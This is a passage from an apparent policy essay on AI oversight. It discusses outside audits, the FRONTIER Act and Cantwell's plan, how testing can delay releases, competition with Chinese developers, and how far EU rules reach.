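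These approaches can work together, as they do in finance, where the law requires an audit, private firms carry it out and a public board inspects those firms. Cantwell's plan and the FRONTIER Act both combine public rules with outside auditors, but neither fully settles what happens after a bad audit. Requiring an outside audit would produce more findings, but without a duty to respond, many of them could end up like the 154 in the Belfer study.

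### Speed and competition with China

Any test that a developer has to wait for can delay a release. The consultancy RANE (2026) argued that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad.

How much oversight delays a release depends on when it starts. For example, a government tester could have worked for several weeks while OpenAI was strengthening Astra's safeguards, without delaying the release further. Oversight is much more disruptive if officials begin only when the model is ready to launch, or if nobody knows how long they will take. A fixed limit of 20 business days, after which the company could go ahead unless the authority gave written reasons, would at least let developers plan.

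The American framework also does little about Chinese models. A source told Axios that it relies on companies that want the government's favor, and "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework doesn't restrict open models once they are released, either. American developers could therefore be waiting for a test while a Chinese company releases a similar model that anyone can download.

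A law can reach further, because it can apply to everyone who sells in a market. The EU's duties cover Chinese and American developers alike if they offer their models in Europe. These duties are harder to enforce when the developer has no office in Europe and people can download the model from elsewhere.
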